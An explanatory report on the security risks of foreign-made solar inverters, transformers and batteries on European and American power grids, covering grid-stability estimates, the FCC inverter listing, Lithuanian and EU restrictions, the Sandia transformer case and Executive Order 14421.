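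The grid's frequency initially falls at roughly 50 × *P* / (2 × *E*) hertz per second, where *P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines connected to the grid. If *E* is 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible figure for continental Europe, losing 3 GW would lower the frequency by about 0.05 Hz in the first second. Losing 30 GW would lower it by about 0.5 Hz, endangering the grid before operators could respond. Solar panels do not spin, so on a sunny day with few conventional generators running, *E* is smaller and the frequency falls faster.

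Several kinds of reserve then respond, according to the grid operators' *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019). The first are frequency containment reserves, power plants and batteries that automatically raise their output as the frequency drops and must respond fully within about 30 seconds. They stop the fall, and slower reserves then bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. Operators activate some of these slower reserves manually, which takes up to 15 minutes. If the frequency still falls to about 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid.

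Grid operators in continental Europe have historically sized the containment reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. *All Continental Europe TSOs’ proposal for assumptions and methodology* (2025), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this the reference incident, meaning the worst combination of failures the operators expect. The document's newer method starts with a reserve of 3,000 megawatts and tests it in a computer model. If the reserve would fall short more than once in 20 years, the operators add 100 megawatts and test again.

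To cut 3 gigawatts of supply, an attacker would have to switch off 600,000 typical 5-kilowatt home inverters at the same moment if all were running at full output, or 1.2 million at half output. If the attacker could reach only 70% of the units, about 860,000 would have to be in operation in the first case and 1.7 million in the second. Switching off sixty 50-megawatt solar farms at full output would also cut 3 gigawatts. At night, the attack would have no effect on solar panels without batteries.

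An attacker would have to stop the inverters at nearly the same time. If they stopped over the course of an hour, operators could replace the lost power in stages, much as they do every evening when the sun sets. Code that waits for a set time on each inverter's clock would synchronize the shutdowns, at least among inverters that keep accurate time.

Losing 3 GW would not by itself black out Europe, because the reserve is meant to cover that loss. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped at the same time and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, according to SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study the industry's trade body commissioned from the consultancy DNV. The danger is greater if the loss is much larger or coincides with another failure. On November 4, 2006, a disturbance split the continental grid into three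 parts. The western part was suddenly short of about 9 GW, its frequency fell to about 49 Hz, and around 15 million households lost power. To remove 9 GW, an attacker would have to shut off 1.8 million 5-kilowatt inverters running at full output, and probably more to do the same damage to an undivided grid, which has more generators to share the loss.

### Voltage and the 3 GW warning

SolarPower Europe warns that a "targeted compromise" of 3 GW could have significant implications for the grid, although the study also describes the grid as "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation. The warning is more about voltage than frequency.

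Besides delivering power, an inverter can raise or lower the local voltage through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Someone who controlled many inverters in one region could switch them all repeatedly between raising and lowering the voltage. The swings might trigger the protective equipment at nearby power plants and substations, which would then disconnect and make the shortage worse. Attacking one region's voltage might take fewer inverters than attacking the grid's frequency, because voltage is local, while frequency is nearly the same across the continent and the whole grid helps to correct it.

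DNV could not establish how far or how quickly existing controls would counter these swings. It left the detailed results out of the public version for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the 3 GW threshold. But voltage problems can cause a large blackout. On April 28, 2025, voltage rose in Spain, and power plants in the south producing roughly 2 GW disconnected within about 20 seconds. These first losses were smaller than the reference incident, but more plants then disconnected, and both Spain and Portugal lost power. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack.

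### How much capacity each maker could control

SolarPower Europe's study also estimates how much of Europe's solar capacity individual companies could manipulate. Makers shipped about 350 GW of solar inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023. DNV assumed that each maker could reach 70% of its installed inverters, either directly or by sending firmware. On that assumption, it counted seven makers that could manipulate more than 10 GW each and 13 that could manipulate more than 5 GW. Applying 70% to the study's own shipment figures gives six and 12, a small difference that does not affect the argument. These are the six:

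| Maker | Headquarters | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 | 70% of shipments | Share of that 70% that must stop, at half output, to remove 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 GW | 80 GW | 8% |
| Sungrow | China | 54 GW | 38 GW | 16% |
| SMA | Germany | 30 GW | 21 GW | 29% |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 GW | 18 GW | 34% |
| GoodWe | China | 17 GW | 12 GW | 50% |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 GW | 12 GW | 50% |

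The figures are rough, because some of these inverters are no longer in use and others have never had an internet connection. DNV also assumed that anyone with remote access has full control, including the ability to stop an inverter and change its software. It based this on the weak access controls it had seen at solar sites, and called it a worst case for some installations. But even if Huawei could reach only 10% of the inverters it shipped, rather than 70%, that would still be more than 11 GW.

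Half the makers in the table are not Chinese, and a hacker who broke into SMA's or SolarEdge's systems could in principle do the same damage as one who broke into Sungrow's. The Chinese makers differ because their government might order them to cooperate and because of their combined size. The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that more than 200 GW of European solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters, which is consistent with the shipment figures for Chinese makers, which total about 226 GW.

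Reuters's comparison of this capacity to more than 200 nuclear power plants is misleading. European solar panels produce on average about an eighth of their rated output, so over a year 200 GW of them supply about as much electricity as 30 large reactors. The effect of a sudden shutdown, however, depends on output at that moment, which around noon in early summer can be several times the average.

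Experts told Reuters that an attacker who controlled 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe. Christoph Podewils, the manufacturing council's secretary general, told DW that roughly 10 GW would be enough for major disruption. The 2006 blackout makes the higher figure more plausible if the attacker only cut generation, but the lower one might be enough if the attacker chose the region well and also manipulated voltage. Podewils speaks for companies that would gain from restrictions on Chinese inverters, but his estimate is the less alarming of the two. DW also reported that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

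## Restrictions on Chinese-made inverters in the United States and Europe

Governments began to restrict Chinese-made inverters in 2025 and 2026, although no case of sabotage was known. Lithuania cut off Chinese companies' remote control of power plants but let owners keep the equipment. The United States barred the sale of new foreign-made models while letting manufacturers stay connected to inverters already installed. The European Union stopped funding projects that use Chinese inverters but did not ban their purchase.

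### The American listing and its revision

On July 27, 2026, a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a National Security Determination on inverters. The next day the FCC added foreign-produced inverters to the Covered List "regardless of the nationality of the producer". The entry therefore covers German inverters and American-brand inverters built in Thailand as well as Chinese ones.

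Steptoe's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters to the Covered List* explains that the original definition covered devices that convert current in either direction. The devices also had to have parts for remote communication through "Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connections". Inverters at large solar farms often communicate over fibre or Ethernet cable, and *It Happened*, by the law firm Stoel Rives, argued that "similar" might mean wireless only. The inverter determination lacked the phrase "wired or wireless", which appeared in a determination on robots issued the same day. Leading manufacturers were telling clients that their products would probably escape the ban, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US manufacturing poised to meet new inverter demand following FCC ban*. If they were right, the listing would have missed some of the largest inverters on the grid, each of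 which can carry as much power as several hundred home units.

The Department of War rejected that reading on August 19, and the FCC revised the entry the next day. The entry now covers inverters with wired connections, as well as those only "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" a communication part, even if none is fitted. A maker therefore can't avoid the restrictions by shipping an inverter with an empty slot and selling the modem separately. Even removing the part may not exempt the device, according to Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*.

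The revision otherwise narrowed the entry to grid-interactive inverters, which run in parallel with the public grid and sometimes feed power into it. The department reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid can cause only local problems. Rectifiers, which only convert alternating current into direct current, are also excluded, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the change makes the listing less likely to cover ordinary data center power equipment, including uninterruptible power supplies.

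### Three ways off the list

Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) stresses that a maker of grid-interactive inverters needs to meet only one of these conditions:

- The inverter is eligible for the advanced manufacturing tax credit, known as Section 45X, which rewards production in the United States.
- It counts as a domestic product under federal purchasing rules, whose 65% threshold for domestic parts rises to 75% in 2029.
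- The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants it a Conditional Approval.

The August revision added the tax-credit exemption. The Department of War reasoned that Congress and the president had already decided to treat these inverters as domestic. That is an argument about industrial policy, since a factory in Texas can ship firmware as vulnerable as one in Shenzhen. But a test in a 2025 tax law, aimed largely at China, denies the credit to products made with "material assistance" from prohibited foreign entities, including companies under Chinese control. The exemption therefore mainly helps American, European and Korean companies that assemble inverters in the United States but use too many imported parts to reach the 65% threshold.

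The domestic-product rule has no such test. Stoel Rives notes that a foreign-owned manufacturer's American-built inverter may qualify if it contains enough domestic parts. The listing would not stop a Chinese-owned factory in the United States from selling new models that run firmware written in China. The place of assembly is a poor test of risk if the danger is an order from Beijing delivered through an update.

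The published guidance for Conditional Approval focuses mostly on ownership, supply chains and factories. Applicants have until January 1, 2028. They must name every owner with a stake of 5% or more, give the country of origin of each component and of the firmware, and say who is responsible for updates. They must also present a dated plan for making inverters in the United States, with planned spending, hiring and quarterly progress reports. Stoel Rives found no code audit in the guidance and no way to prove that a device resists remote manipulation. The agencies say they will assess security risks, and the answers about updates would help them do so. A maker with no plan for an American factory appears to have little chance of approval, even if its firmware is excellent.

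### What the listing leaves in place

American owners can keep their foreign inverters, and stores and importers can keep selling models that the FCC authorized before July 28, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The June ban on importing older models does not apply to these inverters. The listing does not restrict federal purchases, although a defense act passed in December 2025 bars the use of its funds for Chinese inverters, according to the IEA.

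Existing models can also receive software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) covers all updates that keep the devices working, including security patches. The commission had already granted similar waivers for drones and routers and then extended them, so it may well extend this one. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a maker that can no longer buy a certain chip may be unable to substitute another. Existing models will therefore probably disappear from the market gradually.

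Wood Mackenzie estimates that suppliers have delivered more than 200 GW of inverters for American commercial and utility-scale solar projects over the past decade, including more than 70 GW from companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies' share rose to nearly half of the market in 2024 and 2025. The listing does nothing to protect the 70 GW already delivered from the remote shutdowns that the determination warned about. The agencies could have made the waiver conditional on, for example, having an American company check and distribute the updates. The president's executive order on the bulk-power system, issued a month later, lets the Energy Department impose such conditions on some large inverters.

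The public case for the listing contains no allegation that anyone found malicious parts. The quoted passages describe what connected inverters could allow and cite the lack of a secure domestic supply chain in the United States. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* notes that the decision came months after the Energy Department's inspections. It adds that the determination used 2020 data for its claim that American companies made only 7% of the inverters shipped in the country.

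The supply argument explains the scope of the listing better than the sabotage argument does. The listing includes German inverters, but Germany is unlikely to order SMA to cause a blackout in the United States, so preventing sabotage alone would be little reason to include them. Including them makes sense if the rule is meant to bring factories to the United States.

### American replacement capacity

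American factories may be able to fill much of the gap, but probably not immediately. PV Tech's research arm expected the country to be able to make 40 GW of inverters a year by the end of 2026, less than the government's forecast of utility-scale solar installations for that year. According to Wood Mackenzie, manufacturers have announced enough projects to raise annual capacity above 100 GW by the end of 2027. Announced factories often open late, so that figure is closer to an upper estimate. Wood Mackenzie expects average prices to rise in 2027 and then moderate.

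Sungrow, China's largest inverter maker after Huawei, was more pessimistic. In early July, when the ban was still only a reported plan, it said that the United States might need five years to build its own supply chain and that China had taken 20, according to Xu (2026), in *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn*. Sungrow has an obvious commercial interest in saying this. But its estimate and Wood Mackenzie's figure could both be right, because Sungrow was talking about the whole industrial chain, including components, and the Wood Mackenzie figure covers only factories that make finished inverters. Older models can still be sold, which gives American developers some time.

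### Lithuania's ban on remote control

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that prevents companies from China and other countries Lithuania considers hostile from remotely accessing the management systems of solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. Legislators cited the inverters' dependence on data and cloud services, according to PV Tech's *EU must ‘act now’ to support inverter manufacturers*. Lithuania also had a particular reason to worry about sudden power losses, because in February 2025 the Baltic states would leave the Russian-controlled grid and join the continental European one through a single line to Poland.

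The IEA reports that the law has applied to new sites since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026, and that some older plants need retrofits to comply. In practice, an owner can keep a Chinese inverter but must put a control system run by someone else between the inverter and its maker. The maker can still write updates, but the owner or a trusted contractor decides whether and when to install them.

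Other European governments have mostly issued warnings. In September 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against letting companies manage equipment remotely from China and named inverters among the products that concerned it. The warning does not ban purchases, but operators of critical systems must consider it in their risk assessments. The Dutch government has said it remains vigilant, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Germany's federal cybersecurity office has described remote access to inverters as a point of foreign interference and asked for more supervisory powers, according to the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC).

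Poland may go further. Its state secretary for energy, Wojciech Wrochna, told Reuters that if the government confirms a threat, the answer should be "a total ban" (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*). Lithuania's energy minister no longer thinks his country's remote-access law is enough, and wants new European projects to use inverters made in the EU or the United States.

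### The EU's limit on funding

The European Commission named inverters as a high-risk dependency in a December 2025 policy paper on economic security. In April 2026 it told the institutions that lend or grant EU money to stop supporting energy projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, and it confirmed the decision publicly on May 4. The restriction covers solar, wind and battery storage projects, and includes loans from the European Investment Bank. It also applies to projects in places such as North Africa and the Western Balkans if they connect to the European grid.

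The Commission did not publish the guidance at first, but a spokesperson described it to pv Europe for the article *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending*. A supplier is high-risk if it is owned or controlled by companies registered in a country that the EU has publicly accused of malicious behaviour in cyberspace, currently China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Of these, only China makes many inverters. Projects already in preparation could apply for an exemption if their funders notified the Commission in May and presented them for a decision before November 1. Projects with no connection to the EU grid have until April 15, 2027, with exceptions such as for a delay of more than a year.

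As in the United States, the stated reason was what the equipment could be used to do. A spokesperson said foreign control of inverters "could mean a remote shutdown" of national networks and countrywide blackouts. The Star's *Brussels bans Chinese inverters from EU-funded power projects* (2026) reported that the Commission did not explain what a Chinese company could do to get off the list. A senior official told Reuters that future restrictions would depend "first and foremost" on Chinese behaviour. Sungrow can't change its government's behaviour by improving its firmware.

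Investors and the renewable energy industry asked the European Commission to delay the phase-out of Chinese-made inverters. The Commission refused in September, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

The limit does not affect most buyers, because roughly 80% of European solar and storage demand depends on private or national money, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Ban on inverters from high-risk countries, led by China*. Wood Mackenzie expected the limit to move 4 to 5 GW of demand a year away from Chinese companies, while Abnett and colleagues calculated at least 14 GW a year. The gap probably comes from how each counted projects with partial EU support, such as subsidised home systems in the Baltic states. Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations* reports that in November, after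 the deadline had passed, Wood Mackenzie estimated that the limit would affect a little over 21 GW between 2027 and 2030, in line with its earlier figure. Chinese companies made more than 80% of the inverters shipped to Europe in 2025, so the number of Chinese inverters on the European grid will probably keep growing.

### Cutting off remote control compared with banning purchases

Even a complete ban on buying Chinese inverters would work slowly. If inverters last 15 years and Europeans had installed their 200 GW of Chinese-made capacity at a steady rate over the past 15, about 133 GW would still be running five years after a ban. That is more than 40 times the sudden loss that continental grid operators have traditionally planned for. Even more would actually remain, because Europeans installed most of the capacity recently. Lithuania's approach, by contrast, covers installed equipment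 within a year or two.

It also addresses the sabotage method best supported by evidence. Nearly every modern inverter has a normal connection to its maker, whereas there is little public evidence of hidden radios.

But the Lithuanian rule has gaps that a purchase ban does not. An inverter with a hidden cellular modem would still be reachable. Shutdown code already inside the inverter, like the automatic check that Deye described, may need no connection. Updates also remain a risk unless someone inspects each one before installing it. And the 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out home systems, although 20 homes with 5-kilowatt inverters add up to the same capacity. Regulators would struggle to check hundreds of thousands of home systems, so a rule on what stores may sell is much easier to enforce for them.

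How much a ban on buying Chinese-made inverters improves security depends on what replaces them. An Austrian or American inverter also connects to its manufacturer and may contain Chinese parts, and PV Tech's research arm argued in November 2026 that neither American nor EU policy addresses where components come from. For large plants, a stronger policy would combine trusted suppliers for new equipment with local control of existing equipment. No European government has yet applied both measures to its whole grid.

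### Cost and supply in Europe

Europe could replace Chinese inverters more easily than Chinese solar panels. Its factories could make about 95 GW of inverters in 2025, slightly more than the roughly 90 GW that Europeans bought, according to the IEA. But these factories make too few of some popular types and export part of their output. Wood Mackenzie expects suppliers outside the high-risk countries to be able to offer the European market more than 150 GW a year by the end of 2027.

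The IEA puts the extra cost for a large solar farm at about $13 per kilowatt. For a 50-megawatt farm costing about $38 million, that is $650,000, or just under 2%. Households would pay proportionally more. The premium is about 3% to 4% of the system cost for an ordinary home inverter, but around 20% for hybrid models, which also manage a battery, and for the small inverters that attach to single panels.

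Another obstacle besides money is that Chinese companies have built sales and repair networks across Central and Eastern Europe, often with staff who speak the local language. Jan Krcmar, who heads the Czech Solar Association, told Reuters he expected installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. His association opposes the limit and has Huawei as a member. According to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026), Wood Mackenzie surveyed or interviewed more than 30 companies and associations and estimated much smaller losses of about 3% of solar and storage installations across the EU from 2027 to 2030, and at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe. Even if those figures are somewhat optimistic, Krcmar's looks far too high because the rule does not apply to privately funded projects.

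China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the funding limit and warned of damage to trade and to Europe's energy transition. Sungrow said it complies with EU rules and builds cybersecurity into its products. European makers want the restrictions to go further. The chief executive of Austria's Fronius told Reuters that Chinese inverters should not be allowed to connect to the public grid, and that the company would need stronger restrictions to justify hiring more staff.

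The Commission hopes its revised Cybersecurity Act will give it the power to impose such a ban. If the governments' November changes to that proposal are kept, the Commission would probably need to make a separate case against Sungrow, and it has no public record on the company comparable to its work on Huawei.

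## Chinese-made transformers and batteries on the US power grid

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers. A large one is mostly steel, copper and oil, and has much less software than an inverter. Even so, the US government quietly sent a Chinese transformer to a national laboratory, and nine months later, in May 2020, it issued the first American order against Chinese grid equipment. President Biden suspended that order in January 2021. A second order, signed in August 2026, adds batteries, for which the United States depends far more on China.

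### The transformer sent to Sandia

The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells electricity from dams in the western states, ordered the transformer in September 2017 for a substation at Ault, Colorado. Jiangsu Huapeng (JSHP), based in Changzhou, built the unit, which weighed about 250 tons and cost nearly $3 million. According to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, it was shipped to Houston in August 2019, and before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP not to deliver or install it. WAPA also declined the warranty, then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. About a month later, it signed a $6.1 million contract for equipment at three sites, including another transformer for Ault. The contract record lists Croatia as the place of work.

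The Energy Department was moving its own property, because WAPA is part of the department and had paid in full, though news reports often call the move a seizure. *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) cites a Wall Street Journal report that suspicion fell on a monitor that checks the transformer's insulating oil. JSHP's North American representative, Jim Cai, said that the electronic accessories came from American and British manufacturers, on WAPA's instructions. If so, the suspect part may not have been Chinese, although JSHP's workers could have altered it, as ZPMC's could have altered ABB's parts for port cranes. Cai said none of the more than 7,000 large transformers the company had delivered worldwide had had a cybersecurity incident.

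The Energy Department has not published Sandia's findings. WAPA's chief executive told Vice that the information was protected because it concerned critical infrastructure. Two people have since made dramatic claims about what Sandia found.

Joe Weiss, a veteran industrial control systems specialist, wrote in May 2020, without giving a source, that a utility had found "hardware backdoors" in a Chinese transformer when it tested the unit on delivery. Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) reviewed the claim for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* and gave it a credibility score of 0. Vice took this as a dismissal, but on the institute's scale 0 means "cannot be determined". The WAPA transformer went from the port to Sandia, as the grid security blogger Alrich (2020) describes, so no utility could have tested it at a substation. In another post,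 *Information sharing on control system cyber incidents isn’t working*, published by Control Global, Weiss refers to a second Chinese transformer, with a "known backdoor", at an American substation. No utility has publicly confirmed that such a transformer exists.

The other claim came from Latham Saddler, who was better placed to know because he had directed intelligence programmes at the National Security Council under President Trump. He said in a July 2021 interview that the laboratory had found hardware that let somebody in China "switch it off". Secure the Grid's *Chinese Transformer Complaint Filed with U.S. Government* (2021), a petition by the campaigner Michael Mabee, treats this as confirmation. If Saddler was right, the transformer had at least an undocumented capability and perhaps a malicious design. But he did not describe the hardware or say how he knew about it, and no public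 document or statement by another official supports his claim.

The government's behaviour is ambiguous too. Replacing a new $3 million transformer suggests real concern, but WAPA decided to divert the unit before anyone could have inspected it, so the decision doesn't show what an inspection found. Afterwards, according to Behr and Vasquez, federal leaders did not warn the major power companies, although JSHP alone had delivered more than 100 transformers to the United States and Canada. If the government had found a remote off-switch in one of them, it would have had strong reason to get the others checked. It may have done so secretly, but the public evidence in the Sandia case establishes only a suspicion.

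### Which parts of a transformer can be attacked

A transformer changes voltage by means of copper windings around a steel core, in a tank of oil. The number of turns in each winding sets the voltage, and that part of the machine needs no electronics. Craig Stiegemeier, a transformer product manager at ABB, told E&E News in April 2019 that the origin of the core and coils was not a real concern. He was more worried about the digital monitors and sensors that manufacturers add. These are the parts that matter most:

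| Part | What it does | What tampering could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Load tap changer | Adjusts the voltage by connecting a different number of turns | Voltage too high or too low |
| Cooling controls | Start fans and pumps when the transformer gets hot | Overheating, which ages the insulation |
| Oil monitor | Looks for signs that the insulation is breaking down | A false alarm or a missed fault |
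| Sudden pressure relay | Detects the pressure jump from an internal fault and signals circuit breakers to disconnect the unit | A needless disconnection, or none when the unit needs one |

The easiest attack would be to send a false signal that makes the circuit breakers disconnect a healthy transformer, which fits Saddler's phrase about switching it off. Engineers would have to inspect the unit before reconnecting it, which might take days, but grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of any one large transformer. Destroying it would be harder, because an attacker would have to stop the cooling during heavy load, hide the rising temperature from the operators, and get past protective relays, which utilities often buy from other makers.

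Andrew Ginter of the security company Waterfall told Behr and Vasquez that a tampered monitor might also let an attacker take over other computers on the substation's network. This may be the more serious danger, since those computers can control many pieces of equipment. An attacker gains little, however, if the utility has connected the monitor so that it can only send readings outwards. Ginter stressed that nobody had publicly reported such an attack or found malicious software in transformer components.

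Experts disagreed partly because they were imagining different attacks. Weiss had said the backdoors could cause an "Aurora" event, named after a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory. In such an attack, someone opens a circuit breaker and closes it again when a generator is out of step with the grid, and the jolt can wreck the generator. Conway and colleagues pointed out that the Aurora research concerned rotating machines, and a transformer doesn't rotate. A compromised transformer might still give an attacker a route to the breakers, but Weiss had not explained how.

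Conway and colleagues also gave three reasons why a state would rarely choose to plant an attack in equipment before delivery:

- The attacker cannot easily correct mistakes afterwards.
- Discovery would ruin the country's export business.
- The device needs a trigger, and a signal from outside could be as easy to detect as an ordinary intrusion.

The first two are somewhat convincing, although a government about to fight a war over Taiwan might care less about its transformer exports. The third is weaker for a device with its own cellular modem, because the modem's signals never cross the utility's network. The reviewers also suggested that an unexpected chip could be a cheap counterfeit that criminals slipped into the supply chain.

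### The 2020 order and its suspension

President Trump signed Executive Order 13920 on May 1, 2020. It declared a national emergency and let the Energy Department block purchases of grid equipment from companies linked to a "foreign adversary" if they posed an undue risk. Stockton (2020), a former assistant secretary of defense, made the case for the order in *Securing the Grid from Supply-Chain Based Attacks*, arguing that adversaries could use compromised equipment to cut off power to military bases. Several utility executives welcomed the order but said nobody had consulted them. Tom Fanning, then head of the large utility Southern Company, called it "fantastic" and expected companies would now get classified information about suppliers.

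The order took effect immediately but left unclear what it made illegal, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. The department missed its 150-day deadline to write rules. In October it was still reviewing 98 comments, while companies complained of "crippling uncertainty" about what they could buy, according to Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security*.

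In December the department issued a much narrower prohibition order. It covered only utilities that supply military sites designated as critical, and only the equipment between the site and the next substation up the line. Those utilities could not buy Chinese transformers, circuit breakers or voltage-control equipment for 69 kilovolts and above. The ban also covered related software and transformer controls, including the tap changer, the cooling system and the sudden pressure relay. This was a sensible way to limit the cost, since it protected the places where a blackout would do the most military harm.

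In its long explanation of the ban, the department cited Chinese military writing on crippling an opponent's systems at the start of a war, American intelligence assessments of China's hacking, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. It did not mention the Sandia transformer. The department may have had classified reasons for leaving it out, but a confirmed backdoor would have been the strongest argument for the ban.

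The ban took effect on January 16, 2021. Four days later, on his first day in office, President Biden suspended the executive order for 90 days while officials considered a replacement. The department revoked the ban in April, and the emergency lapsed on May 1. An analysis quoted in PV Tech's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* found that the 2020 order had caused a "modest pullback" from Chinese equipment in the short term, and that some lenders had begun to require cybersecurity audits. Transformer deliveries still rose in 2020, although many of those units must have been ordered before May.

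### CATL batteries at Camp Lejeune

The next prominent case involved batteries from CATL, a private Chinese company and the world's largest battery maker. In early 2023 the utility Duke Energy started up an 11-megawatt CATL battery system on land it leases within Camp Lejeune, a large Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Duke disconnected the system that December, amid objections from members of Congress. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Duke would remove it and stop using CATL storage products at its civilian sites by 2027.

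CATL called the accusations "false and misleading". It said the storage products it sold in the United States were passive devices, without communication interfaces that would let the company control them. Duke said the batteries were not connected to the base's computer network.

CATL's reply is right about the cells, which are passive. But a grid battery also needs an inverter and a management system, which measures the cells' voltage and temperature and can disconnect them if they get too hot. A separate controller decides when to charge and discharge. Someone who could change the management system's settings might shut the battery down or, in the worst case, remove a protection against fire. CATL's reply would be strong if other companies supplied and maintained all of the controls, but Duke has not published enough detail to show whether they did.

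Neither Duke nor the lawmakers published evidence that anyone had found a hidden device or misused the batteries. The unnamed sources who told Reuters about radios in Chinese batteries did not identify CATL or any other maker. An 11-megawatt battery is too small for its loss to endanger the wider grid. Duke probably gave up the battery because of its location and the political pressure.

Congress went further in a defense act of December 2023, which bars the Defense Department from buying batteries made by CATL and five other Chinese companies starting in October 2027. In January 2025 the department added CATL to its list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. CATL denied doing so, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies.

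### What Executive Order 14421 prohibits

President Trump returned to the subject on August 26, 2026, with Executive Order 14421, which the White House first published under the number 14420. The order says foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" that allow remote access, but does not say anyone has found one. It adds that data centers, AI and defense production have made the country more dependent on reliable power.

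The finding of risk that the Secretary of Energy must make before prohibiting a transaction has two parts.

First, the equipment must have a link to a Covered Foreign Entity. This term includes countries under an American arms embargo, people and companies subject to their governments' jurisdiction, and others the Secretary designates for harmful conduct. China has been under one since 1989, and few of the other embargoed countries export much grid equipment. The link can come through the maker, a critical component, the firmware, a maintenance contract or remote access. A South Korean transformer with a Chinese oil monitor could therefore meet this part of the test.

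Second, the transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or similar harm to the grid, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security. The first category now includes "supply disruption", which was not in the 2020 order. The Secretary could thus block a plain transformer with no electronics because Beijing might one day cut off spare parts. That concern is reasonable but unrelated to backdoors. China showed that it might use such leverage in October 2025, when it announced that exports of some advanced lithium batteries and battery materials would require licences. It suspended the requirement a month later under the trade truce.

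The equipment list keeps most of the 2020 entries, such as substation transformers, circuit breakers, large generators and industrial control systems. It adds battery storage, grid-connected inverters and uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure. The order still excludes local distribution equipment, such as the transformers on neighbourhood poles.

Some of the order's definitions leave gaps. "Foreign-produced" means that an item is not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. Read literally, this could exempt a battery system assembled in Texas from Chinese cells and controls, while the same system assembled in Mexico would be covered. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump’s bulk power executive order* also asks how the order affects Chinese manufacturers with operations in countries that are not targets. The order seems to cover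 them, because it applies to companies that a Covered Foreign Entity owns or controls, but the department has not confirmed this. Suppliers from allied countries may also be affected, since their batteries, inverters and transformers often contain Chinese components, as the Atlantic Council notes.

The order's timing rule is also unclear. The order applies to transactions "initiated" after August 26 but, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, does not define the word. Suppose a utility signed a contract in 2024 for a Chinese transformer that arrives in 2027. The purchase is exempt if signing the contract initiated the transaction, but not if each import or installation counts separately. Under the order, existing contracts do not override its prohibitions.

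### Equipment already on the grid

The order's most forceful provision lets the Secretary act on equipment that utilities already use, including by ordering its removal. This goes beyond the inverter listing, which left existing units in place and let their makers keep updating them. The power to order isolation may be the most useful, because it can close a remote connection while leaving the equipment running.

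Before ordering isolation or stricter measures, the Secretary must consider reliability, continuity of service, safety and the availability of secure replacements. The Secretary may also phase in compliance. The requirement to consider these factors is weak, because the order sets no limit on how much unreliability is acceptable and does not require approval from the grid's reliability regulators. It also offers no compensation. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order gives no indication of whether projects would get relief from federal deadlines if they had to replace equipment.

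Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* identifies a second, broader power in another section of the order, which lets the Secretary require the replacement of "equipment posing an unacceptable risk to national security". The section does not expressly limit this power to the listed equipment or to Covered Foreign Entities. It is unclear how far a court would let the department use it. The rules could remove the doubt by applying the same tests and safeguards to every replacement order.

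To avoid a prohibition, companies can apply for a licence or negotiate safeguards, which might include keeping the maker out of the control system. The department may also publish a list of prequalified equipment and vendors that are exempt from the normal test. Prequalification would make purchasing much easier, but the Secretary can still block a deal with a listed vendor.

### The department asks for advice

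The order gave the Energy Department 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish implementing rules "as needed". On September 9 the department published a request for information, with comments due a month later. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists the topics, which include the definition of a covered transaction, compliance costs and American manufacturing capacity. The Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) promised "a predictable path forward" for existing equipment and future purchases.

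The questions suggest that the department lacks basic information about what is on the grid. According to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), the department asked what records owners keep on each piece of equipment, including its country of manufacture, firmware version and remote connections, and which of these records are commonly missing. Mabee had asked regulators for a survey of Chinese equipment five years earlier. The department also asked which measures short of removal would work, such as replacing the firmware or separating the equipment from other networks, and how to check that they stayed effective. Those questions are encouraging because the port cases showed that a disconnected modem can be reconnected.

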